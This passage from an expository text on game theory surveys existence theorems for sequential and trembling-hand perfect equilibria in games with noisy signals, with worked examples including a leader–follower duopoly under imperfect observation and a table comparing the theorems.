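The supremum is over all finite partitions of the signals into sets $Y_j$ and all choices of action sequences $z_j$. Because the action sequences may differ from one set to the next, the norm is stricter than ordinary total variation. If the distribution meets the requirement, its density varies continuously with actions and stays below an integrable function that does not depend on them. Fabbri and Moroni show that continuity in total variation alone does not guarantee this.

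One existence theorem covers general states and signals, including signals from a continuum, and an infinite horizon. Action sets must be compact and countable, like the set containing 0 and the numbers $\pm1/n$. Payoffs must be continuous in actions but not necessarily in states, and the largest possible expected payoffs in each period must have a finite sum across periods. Under these conditions, a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium exists. It is also subgame perfect, except perhaps in a negligible set of subgames.

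When there are only countably many actions, players can give every action positive probability. Fabbri and Moroni can therefore impose minimum probabilities and let them go to zero, as in the proof for finite games, except that the minimums must differ between actions to keep their sum small. Convergence has to apply to whole sequences of a player's actions, because taking limits separately for each period can lose the correlation between them. For example, if a player sees a number and chooses left or right twice according to its $n$th digit, the two choices always agree, but as $n$ grows, the separate limits would wrongly describe them as two independent coin tosses.

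The limit strategy may give some actions probability zero. To find what the player would do after such an action, Fabbri and Moroni take a separate limit of the constrained strategies' behaviour after that action.

A little private noise is often enough to satisfy the condition. For example, each player may see a real number plus an independent normal or uniform error, as long as the number varies continuously with past actions. This covers models in which firms see noisy signals of demand or bidders see noisy signals of an object's value. If there are finitely many actions, players may observe past actions exactly.

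Fabbri and Moroni apply this to a version of the four-player game in which player 1 chooses $a$ from 0 and the numbers $\pm1/n$, and loses $a^2/2$ instead of $a^2$. Players 3 and 4 now see the earlier moves with independent errors, uniform between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, where $\delta$ is one of player 1's available numbers. In an exact equilibrium, player 1 chooses $\delta$ or $-\delta$ with equal probability, player 2 tosses a fair coin, and players 3 and 4 each follow the sign of the number they see. The errors are never large enough to reverse the sign, so players 3 and 4 always agree.

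In the original game, player 1 could always gain by choosing a number closer to 0. With noise, player 1 would gain only $3\delta^2/8$ by choosing $\delta/2$. But players 3 and 4 would each misread the sign with probability 1/4, so they would disagree with probability $2\times1/4\times3/4=3/8$. Player 1 loses 10 when they disagree, so the expected loss would be 3.75.

### Continuous actions

Greinecker and colleagues adapt the idea to players who choose from a continuum. One player moves in each period, and simultaneous moves fit by having the later mover learn nothing about the earlier move. Let $h$ be the full history before period $\tau$. The player who moves in that period receives a signal $s$ such that

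$$\Pr(s\in E\mid h)=\int_E g_\tau(h,s)\,\mu_\tau(ds)$$

for every set $E$ of signals, where $\mu_\tau$ is a fixed distribution. For each signal, the density $g_\tau$ must be continuous in all past actions, and it must stay below an integrable function of $s$. Payoffs must be bounded and continuous in actions, but may jump as signals change. The available actions must form compact sets that vary continuously with the player's own past actions. The horizon may be infinite, and there may even be countably many players.

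The signalling game, in which the sender gets $-\lvert t-b+a\rvert$ and the receiver wants to match the sign of $a$, shows what such noise achieves. Suppose the receiver sees $a$ plus an error between $-h$ and $h$, whose density has the shape of a triangle with its peak at 0. (Uniform errors would not do, because their density jumps as $a$ varies.) If the receiver follows the sign of the signal, a sender of type 1 that chooses $a$ between 0 and $h$ expects

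$$-a-2\cdot\frac{(h-a)^2}{2h^2}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the error reverses the sign, which lowers the sender's payoff by a further 2. The best choice is $a=h-h^2/2$, and for type −1 it is $-a$. With $h=0.1$, the sender chooses $\pm0.095$, and the receiver misreads the sign about once in 800 plays. The receiver's reply is also optimal, so this is an exact equilibrium. Such an equilibrium exists for every small positive $h$, but as $h$ goes to zero, these equilibria approach the entangled distribution that no strategies can produce, so they do not provide a solution to the game without noise.

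### Strategic measures

To prove existence in general, Greinecker and colleagues replace each strategy with a strategic measure, the distribution of a player's own signals and actions that would result if each signal were drawn independently from $\mu_\tau$, regardless of past play. Strategic measures extend Milgrom and Weber's distributional strategies to players who move several times.

Suppose player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 sees a signal, $l$ or $r$, that is correct with probability 0.9. Let $\mu$ be a fair coin toss, so that the density is 1.8 for a correct signal and 0.2 for a wrong one. If player 1 chooses L half the time and player 2 answers $l$ with R 30 per cent of the time, then $m_1(L)=0.5$ and $m_2(l,R)=0.5\times0.3=0.15$. The probability of the play $(L,l,R)$ is

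$$m_1(L)\cdot1.8\cdot m_2(l,R)=0.5\times1.8\times0.15=0.135,$$

which equals $0.5\times0.9\times0.3$, as it should. In general, with $g$ the product of all the densities $g_\tau$ and $m_0$ the distribution of nature's first move, player $j$'s expected payoff in a game with finitely many periods is

$$U_j(m)=\int u_j\,g\;d(m_0\times m_1\times m_2\times\cdots).$$

Games with infinitely many periods are covered too, because the assumptions make late periods matter little to expected payoffs.

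Each player's set of strategic measures is compact and convex, and expected payoffs are continuous and linear in each player's measure, so a fixed-point theorem gives a Nash equilibrium. Payoffs would not be linear in a behaviour strategy, because the probabilities of a player's successive choices multiply.

A strategic measure omits some information that matters for off-path play. For example, if a patient plans never to take a medical test, the measure does not specify what the patient would do after a bad result. Greinecker and colleagues therefore work with continuations. A $\tau$-continuation of $m_i$ is any strategic measure that agrees with $m_i$ on everything before period $\tau$.

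### Testing behaviour off path

A set $F$ of private histories in period $\tau$ is strategically relevant if some strategy profile reaches it with positive probability and, for each private history in $F$, the set also contains those with the same signals and slightly different past actions. Suppose a firm sets a price and later sees a signal of demand. The set "the price was between 0.3 and 0.4 and the signal was above 2" is strategically relevant if such signals can occur, but the set "the price was exactly 0.3" is not, because it excludes nearby prices. Testing at nearby prices is enough because payoffs and signal densities vary continuously with the price.

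Every profile of full-support strategies reaches every strategically relevant set with positive probability. Full support was not enough in the game where player 2 should match nature's draw exactly, but that game has discontinuous payoffs and perfect observation, and the conditions here rule out both.

A profile $m$ of strategic measures is a sequential equilibrium if some sequence of profiles $m^n$ converges to it and meets two conditions. First, every strategically relevant set has positive probability under each $m^n$. Second, for every $\varepsilon>0$, once $n is large enough, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another $\tau$-continuation, given any strategically relevant set in period $\tau$. In standard finite games, this definition selects the same strategy profiles as Kreps and Wilson's, apart from the behaviour that strategic measures leave out.

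To prove that a sequential equilibrium exists, Greinecker and colleagues start with a full-support measure $m_i^*$ for each player. Let $M_i$ be the set of all player $i$'s strategic measures and $M_i^*(\tau)$ the set of $\tau$-continuations of $m_i^*$. For each $n\ge2$, they restrict player $i$ to

$$M_i^n=\sum_\tau\frac1{n^\tau}M_i^*(\tau)+\Big(1-\sum_\tau\frac1{n^\tau}\Big)M_i,$$

where the sums cover the periods in which player $i$ moves. So with probability $1/n^\tau$, the player must follow the full-support strategy before period $\tau$ but may choose freely from then on. These restricted sets are still compact and convex, so the restricted game has a Nash equilibrium $m^n$.

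Now take a strategically relevant set $F$ in period $\tau$. Wherever the player is free to choose from period $\tau$ onwards, it must already be playing optimally given $F$, since otherwise it could raise its overall payoff. It can play badly only where the restriction continues beyond period $\tau$. Given $F$, the probability of this is at most

$$\frac{\sum_{t>\tau}n^{-t}}{\sum_{t\ge\tau}n^{-t}}=\frac1n .$$

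The weights shrink so fast from one period to the next that a player who has reached $F$ by following the full-support strategy has most likely just become free to choose. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the player can therefore gain at most $1/n$ by deviating. By compactness, there is a convergent subsequence, and its limit is a sequential equilibrium.

### A duopoly with noisy observation

Two firms sell the same product at no cost. If one produces $q$ and its rival $r$, the price is $1-q-r$ and the first firm's profit is $q(1-q-r)$. Its best response to $r$ is

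$$R(r)=\frac{1-r}{2}.$$

If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9 in the Cournot equilibrium. If one firm leads and the other sees its quantity exactly, the leader maximises $q(1-q-R(q))=q(1-q)/2$. It produces 1/2 and earns 1/8, while the follower produces 1/4 and earns 1/16. The leader induces the follower to produce less by committing to a large output.

In 1995 Kyle Bagwell argued that the leader's advantage from moving first depends on perfect observation. Giovanni Maggi extended the argument to continuous quantities in 1999, and Greinecker and colleagues use his model. In it, the follower sees a signal whose possible values form an interval around the leader's true quantity. Its density is continuous, so it falls to zero at both ends of the interval.

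Suppose the leader always produces 1/2. The follower then knows this without looking at the signal, and produces 1/4 after every signal it expects. If the leader cuts its output by a small amount $x$, it gains about $x/4$ as long as the follower still produces 1/4. If the signal's error has a triangular density between $-h$ and $h$, the follower sees an unexpected signal with probability only $x^2/(2h^2)$, so for small enough $x$ the gain outweighs any punishment. The same argument rules out every fixed quantity except 1/3, which is already the best response to the follower's reply. Both firms therefore produce 1/3 in every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

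That equilibrium relies on an empty threat if the noise is small. To stop the leader from producing 1/2, the follower must keep its output high after signals near 1/2. But after these signals the follower knows that the leader produced about 1/2, so its best response is to produce about 1/4. Sequential equilibrium requires the follower to respond optimally to these signals because every such interval of signals is strategically relevant.

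One can calculate how much this guarantees the leader. Let $\delta$ be the greatest width of the interval of possible signals. If the leader produces 1/2, the signal is within $\delta$ of 1/2, so the follower knows that the leader's quantity is within $2\delta$ of 1/2. The best response changes half as fast as the leader's quantity, so the follower produces at most $1/4+\delta$. The leader therefore earns at least

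$$\frac12\left(1-\frac12-\frac14-\delta\right)=\frac18-\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The leader must earn at least this guarantee in any sequential equilibrium. With $\delta=0.01$, the guarantee is 0.12, compared with a payoff of 1/9 (about 0.111) in the Cournot equilibrium. The guarantee exceeds 1/9 whenever $\delta<1/36$, so the Cournot outcome is then not a sequential equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium exists by the general theorem, and the leader must randomise in it. Since the follower then doesn't know the leader's quantity in advance, it has a reason to respond to the signal.

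The result depends on the errors having a limited range. In Bagwell's original model, every signal can follow every quantity. A follower that expects the Cournot quantity can always attribute a surprising signal to noise, so sequential equilibrium does not exclude the Cournot outcome. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens found a mixed equilibrium of that model in which the leader keeps its advantage, but they needed a separate principle to select it.

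### Games outside the theorem

Greinecker and colleagues exclude any game in which a player perfectly observes an action chosen from a continuum, because the distribution $\mu_\tau$ would have to give positive probability to every possible observation, and it can do so for only countably many. This rules out the games by Harris and colleagues that lack equilibria, but also the duopoly with perfect observation, which has a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

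Their sequential equilibria also do not include beliefs, because the beliefs along the approximating sequence may have no useful limit. An analyst therefore cannot judge the equilibrium by asking whether its off-path beliefs are plausible. Kreps and Wilson considered being able to do this a main advantage of their approach.

Fabbri and Moroni's class is broader in most other respects, as it allows simultaneous moves and lets players be unaware of whether others have moved. But it requires finitely many players, countable action sets and payoffs that are sums over periods. Myerson and Reny's regular projective games allow players to see one another's continuous actions exactly. These games overlap with Greinecker and colleagues' class only when players observe nothing but nature's moves and no two players observe the same move.

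| Theorem | Horizon | Actions | Signals | Payoffs | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | finite or infinite | continuum | all past moves, plus public random numbers | continuous | subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with added signals |
| Manelli | one move by each of two players | continuum | sender's signal, plus a free message | continuous | sequential equilibrium of the game with messages |
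| He and Sun | finite or infinite | continuum | all past moves and a sufficiently random state | continuous in actions | subgame-perfect equilibrium |
| Milgrom and Weber | one period | continuum | private types with absolutely continuous information | continuous in actions | Nash equilibrium |
| Kojevnikov and Song | one period | continuum | private types, no common prior, beliefs with densities relative to one product distribution | continuous in actions, and some discontinuous cases | Bayesian equilibrium, optimal for every type |
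| Jacobovic and Solan | one period | continuum | nested | continuous in actions | $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$ |
| Fabbri and Moroni | finite or infinite | countable | sequential absolute continuity | continuous in actions, summed over periods | trembling-hand perfect equilibrium |
| Greinecker and colleagues | finite or infinite | continuum | densities continuous in past actions | continuous in actions | sequential equilibrium, without limit beliefs |
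| Myerson and Reny | finite | continuum | exact observation of some actions and states | continuous in actions and states | perfect conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$, and a limit distribution that strategies may not produce |
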